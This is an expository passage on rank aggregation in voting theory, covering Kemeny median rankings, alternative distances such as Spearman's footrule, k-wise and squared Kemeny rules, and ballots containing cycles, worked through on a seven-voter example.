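McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of majority wins, losses and ties can come from a profile of rankings if the number of voters is not fixed. Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, extended this to the sizes of the margins, showing that some profile produces any given set of whole-number margins between pairs of candidates, as long as the margins are all even or all odd.

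The proof builds the profile from pairs of ballots. With four candidates, adding the ballots acbd and dbac raises the margin of a over c by two and leaves every other margin unchanged, because both ballots put a above c and they rank every other pair in opposite orders. In general, one ballot starts with x and y and continues with the others in any order, and its partner puts the others first in reverse order and ends with x and y. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) calls two such ballots a *McGarvey pair*. Adding enough of these pairs produces any set of even margins. For odd margins, one starts with a single ballot, which gives every pair a margin of 1 in one direction or the other, so the changes still needed are all even.

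This method can use more voters than necessary. Starting from badc, it needs 15 ballots to reproduce the margins of the seven-voter profile. Monjardet and colleagues state that, unless every margin is zero, a suitable profile exists for any number of voters that is at least the sum of the positive margins and has the same parity as the margins. For the seven-voter margins, this sum is 18.

Fewer voters are enough if only the winner of each pair matters, not the margin. According to *What majority decisions are possible*, McGarvey's construction used m(m − 1) voters for m candidates, Stearns reduced this to m, and Erdős and Moser reduced it to the order of m/log m. A simple counting argument shows that this order is the best possible in general.

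So majorities can form any pattern of cycles even when every ballot is a ranking. Peters explains that this is why the median ranking problem is NP-hard, since any feedback arc set problem can be turned into an election by giving every arc a margin of 2. Having a small fixed number of voters does restrict which majority graphs are possible. However, *Recognizing $k$-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, deciding whether that many rankings can produce a given majority graph is NP-complete.

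### Neighbours, intervals and unanimous preferences

Every *interval* of a median ranking, meaning a run of consecutive candidates, is a median ranking of its own members. Rearranging the candidates within an interval changes no comparison that involves a candidate outside it. If a rearrangement reduced the total distance on the interval, it would therefore also reduce the total distance of the whole ranking, which is impossible for a median.

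For an interval of two candidates, this means each candidate in a median ranking beats or ties the one immediately below it. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so each candidate beats the next. In the ranking cbad, c beats b by 3, b beats a by 3 and a beats d by 7.

A candidate who beats all the others therefore comes first in every median ranking, since otherwise that candidate would have to lose to or tie with the one ranked just above. Likewise, if every member of a group beats every candidate outside it, all the members rank above all the outsiders. Otherwise some outsider would rank immediately above a member who beats that outsider.

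The interval property applies only to consecutive candidates. If b withdraws from the seven-voter election, a beats both c and d, and d beats c, so the median ranking is adc. Candidate c falls from first place to last, although no voter has changed how they rank a, c and d.

Checking neighbouring candidates is not enough either. In badc, b beats a, a beats d and d beats c, and every interval of two or three candidates is a median ranking of its members, but the whole ranking is not a median. It fails another test, given by Monjardet and colleagues. Wherever a median ranking is cut in two, the margins by which candidates above the cut beat candidates below it must add up to at least as much as the margins in the opposite direction. Otherwise, moving the whole lower part to the top would reduce the total distance. If badc is cut just above c, a and d each beat c by 1, for a total of 2, but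 c beats b by 3. Moving c to the top therefore reduces the total distance by 1 and produces cbad.

Median rankings also keep every unanimous preference. Suppose all n voters prefer x to y, but a median ranking puts y above x. Swapping x and y while leaving every other candidate in place gains the agreement of all n voters on that pair. The only other comparisons that change are those of x and y with each candidate z ranked between them. The old ranking had y above z and z above x, while the new one has x above z and z above y.

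Every voter who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, because all voters put x above y. So N(x, z) is at least N(y, z). Likewise, every voter who prefers z to x also prefers z to y, so N(z, y) is at least N(z, x). The exchange therefore loses no support on the comparisons with z and gains n on the pair x and y, so the original ranking cannot have been a median.

In the seven-voter profile, this guarantees that a ranks above d, despite the cycle. The proof requires each ballot to be a ranking, because it infers a voter's preference between x and z from their preferences on the other two pairs.

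### The number of median rankings

With two voters, any ranking disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair they order differently, but it can agree with both on every pair they order the same way. The medians are therefore exactly the rankings that keep all the comparisons the two voters share (*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, 2026). If the ballots are cbad and badc, the voters agree on the order b, a, d and disagree about c against everyone else. There are four medians, cbad, bcad, bacd and badc, one for each possible position of c.

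If the two ballots are exact opposites, every ranking is a median. The same is true whenever half the voters submit one ranking and the other half submit its reverse, because every pairwise margin is zero. All m! rankings of the m candidates then tie, so with ten candidates there are 3,628,800 medians.

An odd number of voters rules out this extreme case, because no margin can be zero. Each candidate in a median ranking must beat the next, so the ranking traces a path along the arcs of the majority tournament that visits every candidate once. Monjardet and colleagues use a theorem of Noga Alon's from 1990 to bound the number of such paths, and hence the number of medians, by a constant times

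m√m · m!/2ᵐ

when m is large. Nobody knows the exact maximum, but they report results suggesting that it is well below this bound.

Even with three voters, the number of median rankings can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Suppose the candidates are divided into groups of three, and all the voters rank the groups in the same order, but within each group their ballots form the cycle xyz, yzx, zxy. Every median ranking keeps the groups in order because the voters agree on it. Each group can have any of three internal orders, regardless of the orders in the other groups. Ten groups, or thirty candidates, therefore give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 medians. Desharnais and Hamel state a general version. If the ballots are formed by placing each ranking in one set above each ranking in another, the medians are formed by placing each median of the first set above each median of the second.

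Arranging the groups in a cycle as well produces many more medians. Suppose nine candidates form three groups, with a majority cycle inside each group. Every member of group 1 beats every member of group 2, who all beat every member of group 3, who all beat every member of group 1, and every victory, inside or between groups, has a margin of 1. By Debord's theorem, some profile with an odd number of voters has these margins. If the nine candidates are placed around a circle, group by group, the ranking can start at any of the nine places, even in the middle of a group. With three possible internal orders for each group, this gives 9 × 3³ = 243 medians, compared with 27 when the groups are stacked.

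This agrees with a formula that Monjardet and colleagues quote for tournaments whose margins are all 1. When m is a power of 3, the number of medians can reach

3 to the power (3m − 2 log₃ m − 3)/4.

For 27 candidates, that is 3¹⁸, or 387,420,489 rankings tied for first place.

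## How the choice of distance changes the consensus

The seven voters (three cbad, two badc, two adcb) have cbad as their only median ranking under a distance that counts one disagreement for each pair of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders, whichever candidates they are and wherever they stand. Other distances can give other results for the same ballots. Kemeny justified his distance by writing down conditions that a distance between preferences ought to meet and finding that only one distance meets them all.

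### Kemeny's conditions

The conditions apply to weak orders:

- *Metric.* The distance meets the usual requirements, including the triangle inequality.
- *Neutrality.* Renaming the candidates in the same way in both orders leaves the distance unchanged.
- *Additivity.* If R lies between P and Q, then d(P, Q) = d(P, R) + d(R, Q). As before, R lies between P and Q if it contains every ordered pair they share and none that both lack.
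- *Locality.* If both orders begin or end with the same candidates in the same arrangement, deleting those candidates leaves the distance unchanged.
- *Unit.* The smallest distance between two different orders is 1.

The symmetric difference distance is the only one that meets these conditions, and it is still the only one without locality. Dropping locality therefore doesn't help anyone who cares more about first place, although locality looks like the condition that makes the bottom of a ranking count as much as the top. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, proved that the other conditions are enough for rankings without ties, and conjectured the same for weak orders. Can and Storcken (2013) proved the conjecture in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*.

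The main step uses only three candidates. By neutrality, the distance between two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours can depend on the places swapped but not on the candidates' names. Let s₁ be this distance for a swap of first and second place, and s₂ for a swap of second and third. There are two shortest routes from abc to cba, one along each side of the diagram of six rankings. The route through bac and bca has length s₁ + s₂ + s₁, and the route through acb and cab has length s₂ + s₁ + s₂. Every ranking on either route lies between abc and cba, so by additivity both sums equal the distance from abc to cba, and s₁ = s₂. The same argument works for any three consecutive places in a longer ranking. Every swap of neighbours therefore adds the same distance, and the distance between two rankings is proportional to the smallest number of such swaps that turns one into the other.

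The same two conditions determine how ties count. An order that ties a and b lies between one that puts a first and one that puts b first. Swapping the names a and b turns each of these two orders into the other and leaves the tie unchanged, so the tie is exactly halfway between them. With the smallest distance set to 1, a tie against a strict preference adds 1 to the distance and a reversal adds 2.

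Can and Storcken also show that none of the remaining four conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a function that fails it but meets the other three. Doubling the distance violates only the unit condition and has no effect on the medians. The other three conditions matter more. If any two different orders are at distance 1, additivity fails, and the "median" is just the most common ballot. If pairs that include candidate a count twice, neutrality fails. For the seven voters, this doubles the weight of a's majority of 1 over c, so the majorities that cbad contradicts now total 2 + 1 = 3. The ranking badc contradicts only c's majority of 3 over b, so the two rankings tie.

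Kemeny's theorem relies mainly on additivity, and it is a good reason to use his distance if one accepts that assumption. It does not show that additivity is right for every purpose, and several of the alternative distances do not satisfy it.

### Ties and missing candidates

One can also write Kemeny's distance with the scores Kendall used for his correlation coefficient. For each ordered pair (x, y), an order scores 1 if x is ahead of y, −1 if x is behind, and 0 if they tie. The distance between two orders is half the sum, over all ordered pairs, of the absolute difference between their scores.

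Kendall's own coefficient multiplies the scores, which causes trouble with ties. If two judges both tie x and y, the product is 0, as if they had neither agreed nor disagreed, and an order that ties everyone gives 0/0. In 2002, Edward Emond and David Mason replaced the scores with 1 for "ahead or tied" and −1 for "behind". Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, give the resulting coefficient as

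τₓ = (sum of the products of the scores) / m(m − 1),

where m is the number of candidates. Each ordered pair now contributes 1 if the two orders treat it alike and −1 if they do not, so τₓ = 1 − 2d/m(m − 1), where d is the symmetric difference distance. Maximising the average τₓ therefore gives exactly Kemeny's medians. Emond and Mason changed the correlation coefficient, not the consensus.

If a tie counts as half a reversal and all the ballots are rankings, allowing ties in the outcome can never bring it closer to the ballots. An outcome with a group of tied candidates can be compared with two others, one that puts the group in some order and one that puts it in the reverse order. For each pair in the group, every ballot agrees with one of these orders and disagrees with the other, so one adds 0 to the distance and the other adds 2, while the tie adds 1. The remoteness of the tied outcome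 is therefore the average of the other two, so at least one of them is at least as close to the ballots.

A different penalty for ties changes this. Suppose a reversal adds 1 to the distance and a tie against a strict preference adds q, so that Kemeny's distance (halved) has q = ½. Ronald Fagin and colleagues studied distances with an adjustable penalty of this kind in 2004. If q is less than ½, going from "a above b" to "b above a" through a tie adds 2q, which is less than the direct distance of 1, so the triangle inequality fails. One can still minimise the total, but a small q favours ties. For the seven voters, cbad has a total distance of 14 whatever q is. Tying a, b and c above d gives a total of 21q for the three tied pairs, plus 6 for the voters who put d above b or c. This is the best outcome when q is between 2/7 and 8/21 (about 0.29 and 0.38). Below 2/7, tying all four candidates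 is best.

A low penalty makes sense if a tie on a ballot means the voter had no view. If it means the voter judged the two candidates equally good, placing either above the other contradicts the voter, and Kemeny's penalty of half a reversal seems about right.

A ballot can also leave candidates out. In Emond and Mason's convention, as Amodio and colleagues describe it, a candidate the voter did not rank adds nothing to the combined scores. With Kendall's scores, a missing comparison and a tie would both be 0, but with Emond and Mason's, a tie adds 1 in both directions and so counts as support for a tie.

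The choice of distance also affects how much weight a short ballot has. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (2018) describes two extensions of Kemeny's distance. The *projected* distance compares two orders only on the candidates that both rank, so against a complete ranking, a judge who ranks ten candidates contributes 45 pairs and a judge who ranks three contributes 3. The *normalised* version rescales the distance to give every judge the same voting power. This seems fairer when the judges are voters, or reviewers who received different numbers of papers. But if each comparison is a separate piece of evidence, there is a case for giving longer ballots more weight.

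### Shifts in position

Another distance, *Spearman's footrule*, adds up the number of places each candidate moves between two rankings. From cbad to badc, c moves three places and the others move one place each, so the footrule is 6, while the disagreement distance is 3.

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the two are never far apart:

disagreement distance ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × disagreement distance.

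The upper bound holds because swapping two neighbours moves two candidates by one place each, and so changes the footrule by at most 2. For the lower bound, suppose x is above y in the first ranking and below y in the second. If x drops at least as far as y's old place, we assign the disagreement to x. Otherwise x finishes above y's old place and y finishes higher still, and we assign the disagreement to y. A candidate that drops s places reaches or passes only s old places, so it is assigned at most s disagreements. A candidate that rises s places is assigned fewer than s, because each disagreement involves a different candidate finishing between its new place and its old one. The number of disagreements is therefore at most the total number of places moved.

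Swapping two neighbours gives 1 disagreement and a footrule distance of 2, which attains the upper bound. Completely reversing four candidates gives 6 disagreements and a footrule distance of 8.

To find the footrule medians, one needs only each candidate's distance from each place, summed over the ballots. For instance, candidate a is third on three ballots, second on two and first on two, so its total distance from first place is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

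| Candidate | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| b | 9 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| c | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| d | 15 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Each row is smallest at the median of the candidate's positions. If these medians were all different, they would give the consensus. Here the median position is second for both a and b, and third for both c and d.

The best compromise costs 28, and three rankings achieve it:

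- abcd: 8 + 6 + 8 + 6
- bacd: 9 + 5 + 8 + 6
- cbad: 10 + 6 + 6 + 6

No ranking has a total below 28. To show this, we subtract 2 from every entry in the first column of the table, add 1 to every entry in the second and subtract 1 from every entry in the fourth. Every ranking fills each place once, so this lowers every total by 2. The smallest entries for a, b, c and d are then 6, 7, 8 and 5, which add up to 26, so every original total is at least 28. A ranking reaches 28 only if each item has its smallest entry in the adjusted table. Only d has its smallest entry in fourth place, so d must be last. Of the remaining places, c can then take first or third, a can take any, and b can take first or second. This leaves only the three rankings above.

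So cbad is still a median, but it now ties with abcd. The order abcd overrules two majorities of 5 to 2 and one of 4 to 3, and its total disagreement distance is 19, compared with 14 for cbad. The footrule suits cases where each position matters in itself, such as a slot on a results page, and where moving something by three places is worse than moving it by one. It is also much easier to minimise, so it is useful for approximating the Kemeny rule. Minimising the sum of squared shifts instead would give the order of Borda scores, which here is abcd.

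### Giving more weight to the top

Farnoud and colleagues argue for top-weighted distances using a list of the world's ten best cities to live in. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna in the first two places changes the winner, while swapping Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth is hard to notice. The disagreement distance is 1 for both swaps.

Since dropping locality does not help, they weaken additivity. When two rankings disagree on more than one pair, their version requires only that at least one other ranking between them splits the distance exactly. They also allow different rankings to be at distance zero. Under the distances that meet these conditions, a swap of neighbouring places has a weight that depends on the places, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps that turns one into the other. The two routes from abc to cba can now have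 different totals, and the distance is the smaller one. If a swap of places i and i + 1 has weight 0.9 to the power i − 1, exchanging Melbourne and Vienna has weight 1 and exchanging Toronto and Calgary has weight 0.9³, or about 0.73.

In the extreme case, only a swap of the first two places adds to the distance. The distance between two rankings is then 0 if they have the same top candidate and 1 otherwise, so the medians are all the rankings with a plurality winner on top. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) gives axioms for another family of distances, which can treat the top and bottom places differently and treat candidates unequally.

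*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard, 2019) gives more weight to disagreements near the top without setting a weight for each place. Its *k-wise distance* is the number of sets of two to k candidates in which the two rankings have different top members. With k = 2, it is the disagreement distance. With k = 3, swapping the last two candidates in abc changes the top member of only one set, {b, c}, so the distance is 1. Swapping the first two changes the top member of {a, b} and {a, b, c}, so the distance is 2. Candidates near the top have more candidates below them, so they are top in more sets, and disagreements about them count more.

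With k = 3, cbad remains the only median for the seven voters. It has 14 disagreements on pairs and 14 on sets of three, and the runner-up, badc, has 15 of each. But the result can also change completely, as in an election with 100 voters that Gilbert and colleagues take from earlier work by Baldiga and Green:

- 49 voters: xyz
- 48 voters: zyx
- 3 voters: yzx

Candidate y beats x by 51 to 49 and z by 52 to 48, and z beats x by 51 to 49. The majorities form no cycle, and the Kemeny rule returns yzx. However, only three voters have y as their first choice, so putting y on top disagrees with 97 voters about the set {x, y, z}. The 3-wise median is xyz, with 201 disagreements, while yzx has 243. (The footrule gives a third answer, zyx.)

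Gilbert and colleagues count this in favour of their distance, since 49 voters get their first choice instead of three. The example is awkward, though, because the new winner, x, loses to both of the others, and the reverse ranking, zyx, has 202 disagreements, only one more than xyz.

A better argument for the 3-wise distance is that it gives less weight to the order of candidates at the bottom of the ballot. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, suggest that typical voters think about a shortlist of favourites and put the rest in a fairly random order. The disagreement distance counts this noise in full. Larger sets also produce fewer ties. In random elections with 50 voters and 18 candidates, Gilbert and colleagues found an average of 19.7 medians with k = 2, 4.1 with k = 9 and 1.5 with k = 18.

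The drawback of the 3-wise rule is a weaker link with majority rule. Under the Kemeny rule, a candidate who beats every other by any margin comes first. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, prove that under the 3-wise rule a candidate is sure to win with three quarters of the votes in every pairwise contest, but can lose with two thirds. Some candidate wins under either rule, so this result doesn't support their inference that the 3-wise rule is harder to manipulate because winning is harder.

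### The largest distance and the squared distance

Other rules keep the disagreement distance but combine the voters' distances differently. The *centre* rule minimises the largest distance to any ballot, and the *Squared Kemeny* rule minimises the sum of the squared distances. The table gives the figures for four rankings.

| Ranking | Distance to cbad (3 voters) | Distance to badc (2) | Distance to adcb (2) | Sum | Largest | Sum of squares |
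|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbad | 0 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 50 |
| badc | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| acbd | 2 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 3 | 38 |
| abcd | 3 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 53 |

The median, cbad, is at distance 4 from the two adcb voters. No ranking is within 2 of all three kinds of ballot, so the smallest possible radius is 3, which badc, acbd and abcd all achieve. The centre rule suits a small committee in which nobody should be too unhappy with the result, but it ignores how many voters cast each ballot. If a million voters, rather than three, submitted cbad, the centres would be the same, which makes the rule unsuitable for most elections.

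Squaring the distances is a compromise between the two. It penalises large distances heavily but still counts every voter. The winner here is acbd, which nobody submitted but is at distance 2 or 3 from every submitted ranking.

Kemeny proposed both the median and this "mean" in 1959 and did not decide between them. Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean in 1978 because it can go against majority rule, and almost nobody used it afterwards. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, think they dismissed it too quickly. Their example is a website that ranks hotels by several criteria. If a user gives price a weight of 60 per cent, reviews 30 and location 10, the Kemeny rule returns the ranking by price alone, because any ranking with more than half the weight is the median.

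With two criteria, squaring the distances produces a compromise that reflects the weights. Suppose the two rankings disagree on d pairs, and the first has weight α and the second 1 − α. A ranking that lies between them, t swaps from the first, has a weighted sum of distances of αt + (1 − α)(d − t). Unless the weights are equal, this is smallest at one end, t = 0 or t = d. The weighted sum of squares, αt² + (1 − α)(d − t)², is smallest at t = (1 − α)d, rounded to a whole number. Lederer and colleagues applied the squared version to six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by user score differ on ten pairs. With a weight of 70 per cent on price, the result agrees with the price ranking on seven of those pairs and with the score ranking on the other three.

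They prove that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this proportionality and three standard conditions: neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. *Reinforcement* means that if two electorates share some winning rankings, exactly those rankings win when the electorates combine. *Continuity* means that a group with enough weight can prevail over any other.

There is also a guarantee for profiles with many different rankings. Let M be the largest possible distance, m(m − 1)/2. If a ranking has weight α, choosing it as the outcome would give a sum of squares of at most (1 − α)M². An outcome at distance D from it has a sum of at least αD². The winning outcome therefore satisfies

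D ≤ M √((1 − α)/α).

A ranking with 80 per cent of the weight is thus never further than M/2 from the result. The Kemeny rule gives large groups a much stronger guarantee, since it returns any ranking with more than half the weight. Below half, it guarantees nothing, and its result can be the exact reverse of a ranking with 49 per cent. The bound above isn't useful below half either, but Lederer and colleagues prove a sharper one for large numbers of candidates, which rules out the exact reverse of any ranking with more than a quarter of the weight.

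The squared rule needs more information than the pairwise counts. Every margin is zero if the two ballots are abc and cba, and also if they are bac and cab. The Kemeny rule returns all six rankings for both profiles. The squared rule returns the four rankings that nobody submitted, so its result differs between the two profiles.

The choice between the median and the mean depends on what the rankings represent. The median is better if they are noisy reports of one true order, or votes in an election where the majority should prevail, because an extreme minority should not pull the result towards itself. The mean is better if the rankings represent criteria that should all influence the result. Lederer and colleagues also suggest using it for university rankings, and for a hiring committee that wants its list of applicants to reflect the whole department. One could average the underlying prices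 and review scores instead, but then somebody has to decide how many dollars a review point is worth.

### Raising the margins to a power

A ranking's total disagreement distance equals the sum of the majority margins it overrules, plus a constant. In *p-Orderings*, Aazami and Bray (2025) raise each overruled margin to a power p before adding, and choose the ranking with the smallest sum. When p = 1, this is the Kemeny rule.

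As p approaches 0, every overruled margin counts as 1, regardless of its size, so the best ranking overrules the fewest majorities. This is the *Slater rule*, which treats the majority tournament as a single ballot and selects the ranking nearest to it. It suits a sports tournament in which only wins and losses are known.

For the seven voters, badc contradicts one majority, which has a margin of 3, and cbad contradicts two majorities, each with a margin of 1. Their penalties are 3ᵖ and 1ᵖ + 1ᵖ = 2. Every other ranking has a larger penalty than at least one of these two. The Slater rule (p = 0) therefore gives badc, and the result changes to cbad when p rises above ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, where 3ᵖ = 2.

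When p is large, the biggest margin outweighs all the smaller ones together. Aazami and Bray prove that, if the margins are all different and none is zero, every large enough p gives the same result as *Ranked Pairs*, a rule Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The rule goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. Some of the seven voters' margins are equal, but these ties don't affect the result. The rule accepts a over d, then b over a, b over d and c over b, and rejects a over c and d over c, which gives cbad again.

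Ranked Pairs and the Kemeny rule can also disagree. Suppose the majorities have the same winners, but the margin of a over d is 7, those of b over a, b over d and c over b are 5, and those of a over c and d over c are 3. Some profile produces these margins because they are all odd. Ranked Pairs still gives cbad, which overrules two margins of 3. The Kemeny rule now gives badc, which overrules one margin of 5, because 5 is less than 3 + 3. The consensus changes from badc to cbad as p rises past about 1.36, where 5ᵖ = 2 × 3ᵖ. Ranked Pairs is the better choice for someone who thinks that no number of small majorities should outweigh one larger one. The Kemeny rule lets small majorities add up because it counts individual voters' judgements, and two majorities of 3 represent more of these than one of 5.

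Aazami and Bray also explain why they use powers of the margins rather than some other function. They assume that the function is continuous, depends only on the size of the margin, and never decreases as the margin grows. They also assume that multiplying all the margins by the same number multiplies all the values by a common factor, so that ten copies of an electorate give the same result as one. Only a constant times a power of the margin meets these conditions. The conditions do not determine p, but only p = 1 makes the quantity being minimized a sum of distances to the individual ballots. For any election with no tied pairs, the result can change at only finitely many values of p, so one can check how far p can move from 1 before the Kemeny ranking is no longer the result.

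## Ballots that contain cycles and ballots that are circular orders

A "cyclic ballot" can be a set of pairwise choices that contains a cycle, as when a voter prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. It can also be a circular order, such as a seating plan for a round table, where nobody comes first or last. Both kinds of ballot have medians, but only the second needs a new distance.

### Voters whose preferences form a cycle

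A voter who compares candidates two at a time doesn't have to rank them all in one list, and Monjardet and colleagues note that this method often produces cycles. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, give some reasons. The voter may be weighing several qualities at once, or answering piecemeal because there are too many candidates to rank. The voter may also be a country whose preferences are the result of a vote.

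A ballot that contains a cycle is a tournament, and the median procedure applies to it without modification because the remoteness formula uses only the pairwise counts. Since every voter still chooses one candidate from each pair, the median rankings are still those that minimize the total margin of the majorities they overrule.

Fewer voters are needed to produce a given set of margins, however. If n voters are to give x a margin of w over y, then (n + w)/2 of them must prefer x. With tournament ballots, any voters will do, because a choice on one pair doesn't restrict the choices on the others. So n voters can produce any margins of the same parity as n, provided that none is larger than n. A single ballot is enough for the tournament on nine candidates in which every margin is 1, whereas the general guarantee for rankings starts at 37 voters. (With only one ballot, finding the median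 ranking is the problem that the Slater rule solves.)

A cyclic ballot can change which rankings are medians. If a voter prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy each disagree with the ballot on one pair, and their reversals, zyx, xzy and yxz, each disagree on two. Suppose the only other voter submits zyx. Without the cyclic ballot, zyx would be the only median. With it, zyx ties with zxy and yzx at a total distance of 2.

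One guarantee does disappear. When all the ballots are rankings, a median ranking keeps every unanimous preference. With cyclic ballots this is sometimes impossible, since all the voters might submit the same cycle. It can fail even when the unanimous preferences contain no cycle. Suppose five voters compare p, q, r and s:

- all five prefer p to q, and all five prefer r to s;
- four prefer q to r, and four prefer r to p;
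- four prefer q to s, and four prefer s to p.

Two majority cycles include p's victory over q, one passing through r and the other through s. Overruling that victory, which has a margin of 5, breaks both cycles. Keeping it means overruling a margin of 3 in each cycle, for a total of 6. The only median ranking is therefore qrsp, which puts q above p even though every voter prefers p to q.

### Noisy votes about a cyclic truth

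Condorcet's model assumes a true order that voters perceive imperfectly. In the usual version, a voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with a fixed probability p, greater than one half, and starts again if the judgments form a cycle. Elkind and Shah remove the restart, so a ballot can contain cycles. They also let the truth itself be a tournament, with every tournament equally likely before the votes are seen. The best candidate is the one who beats all the others in the true tournament, if there is one.

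This makes the calculation much easier, because each pair can be considered separately. Let φ = (1 − p)/p, which is close to 0 for accurate voters and close to 1 for voters who are nearly guessing. Given the votes, the probability that x is truly better than y is

1 / (1 + φ^w(x, y)),

where the exponent is the margin of x over y. The probability that x is the best candidate is the product of these numbers over all the opponents y. The table shows the results for the seven voters (three cbad, two badc, two adcb).

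| Chance of judging a pair correctly | a is best | b is best | c is best | d is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 15.6% | 14.8% | 13.1% | 3.8% |

The most probable winner is c if voters are right more than about 64 per cent of the time, b between 58 and 64 per cent, and a below that. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent because the true tournament may have no overall winner. If voters are accurate, having no overall winner is by far the most likely outcome, because the cycle in the votes is then probably real.

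Elkind and Shah prove which candidates can win when voters are very accurate and when they are nearly guessing. When the voters are very accurate, each defeat by a margin of k multiplies a candidate's chances by roughly φ to the power k, and victories make hardly any difference. The winner is therefore a candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin. Nicolaus Tideman proposed this rule, as well as the different rule called Ranked Pairs. The totals here are 3 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 10 for d, so c wins. When the voters are nearly guessing, victories and defeats count equally, and the winner is a candidate with the highest Borda score, here a. In both cases the probabilities may also break ties.

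If the truth must be a ranking, the most probable winner comes first in some median ranking when votes are extremely accurate, and is again a Borda winner when votes are extremely noisy. Procaccia and colleagues proved this in 2012. They also proved that finding the most probable winner in this model is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. In the tournament version, finding the winner takes only a short multiplication.

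The comparison led Elkind and Shah to a result about the Kemeny rule itself. If k comes first in a median ranking and t is a winner under Tideman's rule, then moving t to the top and k to second place at most doubles the total overruled margin. The only defeats the new ranking can newly overrule are t's. Their total is no larger than that of k's defeats, all of which the original ranking already overruled.

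The bound cannot be improved. With the three ballots abcd, dabc and cdba, the median ranking is dabc, which overrules one margin of 1. Both a and d win under Tideman's rule, but any ranking with a on top must overrule at least two margins of 1. The best such ranking has a total distance of 8, only 1 more than the median ranking. In simulations with five or seven candidates and as many voters, the Tideman winner's score was on average within 0.3 per cent of the Kemeny winner's. The theorem gives only a winner, and ranking the other candidates remains as hard as before.

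The voters' accuracy is usually unknown, so Elkind and Shah also propose returning every candidate who is the most probable winner at some level of accuracy. In their simulations, this set contained a single candidate more than 80 per cent of the time. The set is less helpful for the seven voters because it excludes only d.

The model's weak point is its assumption that all tournaments are equally likely. Only a fraction m/2ᵐ⁻¹ of the tournaments on m candidates have an overall winner, or about 2 per cent for ten candidates. Someone who believes that the candidates have a true order should therefore treat the model as a fast approximation, which is one of its intended uses.

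### Splitting the margins into two parts

The cyclic ballot on x, y and z gives each candidate one victory and one defeat, so it does not affect which of them has the highest Borda score, but it does affect the median ranking. Any set of margins can be split into one part that determines the Borda scores and another, like this ballot, that does not affect them.

Let β(x) be the sum of x's margins over all the other candidates. This puts the candidates in the same order as their Borda scores, but the average is zero. For the seven voters, β is 5 for a, 3 for b, 1 for c and −9 for d. With m candidates, the *Borda part* of the margin of x over y is

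(β(x) − β(y)) / m,

and the *cyclic part* is whatever remains.

| Pair | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| a over c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a over d | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| b over c | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| b over d | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| c over d | −1 | 2.5 | −3.5 |

The cyclic part is a single cycle in which b beats a, a beats d, d beats c and c beats b, each by 3.5, so each candidate's win and loss cancel out. The Borda part has no cycles, and its margins add up. For example, a's margin over b (0.5) plus b's margin over d (3) equals a's margin over d (3.5).

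A median ranking maximises the sum of w over the pairs it contains, and this sum splits in the same way.

| Ranking | From the Borda part | From the cyclic part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cbad | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| badc | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| adcb | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| abcd | 11 | −7 | 4 |

The ranking abcd is best on the Borda part alone. Four rankings tie for best on the cyclic part alone, each following the cycle from a different starting point: cbad, badc, adcb and dcba. The median is cbad, which does best of these four on the Borda part.

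A profile can have a cyclic part even if its majorities form no cycle. In Condorcet's first example with sixty voters, C beats B by 22 votes, C beats A by 14 and B beats A by 10. The Borda parts of these margins are 16, 20 and 4, which leaves a cycle of weight 6 from C to B to A and back to C. Zwicker calls a cycle like this *hidden*, because the Borda part is large enough to mask it.

### Whether balanced cycles should cancel

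The mathematician Donald Saari argues that the cyclic part should not count. The three ballots xyz, yzx and zxy put each candidate first once, second once and third once. In his view they form a complete tie, like two opposite rankings, and adding them to an election should not change the outcome. *Voting on Cyclic Orders, Representations, and Ties* (Crisman, Holleran and colleagues, 2022) credits Saari's work with showing that for three candidates the cyclic part causes all the paradoxes of pairwise voting. Methods that give points for positions, such as the Borda rule, are unaffected by it.

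Adding ballots that form balanced cycles can change the median ranking. Suppose two voters submit abc and one submits bac, so the median is abc. Now add two voters each for bac, acb and cba, which form two balanced cycles. Then b beats both a and c by 5 to 4, and the median becomes bac, although the Borda winner is still a.

Pairwise counts also cannot distinguish voters with consistent preferences from voters with cyclic ones. The ballots xyz, yzx and zxy give 2 to 1 for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. The ballots xyz and zyx together with one cyclic ballot give the same counts. The best argument on Saari's side is that if we know all three voters have consistent preferences, the pairwise counts throw that information away.

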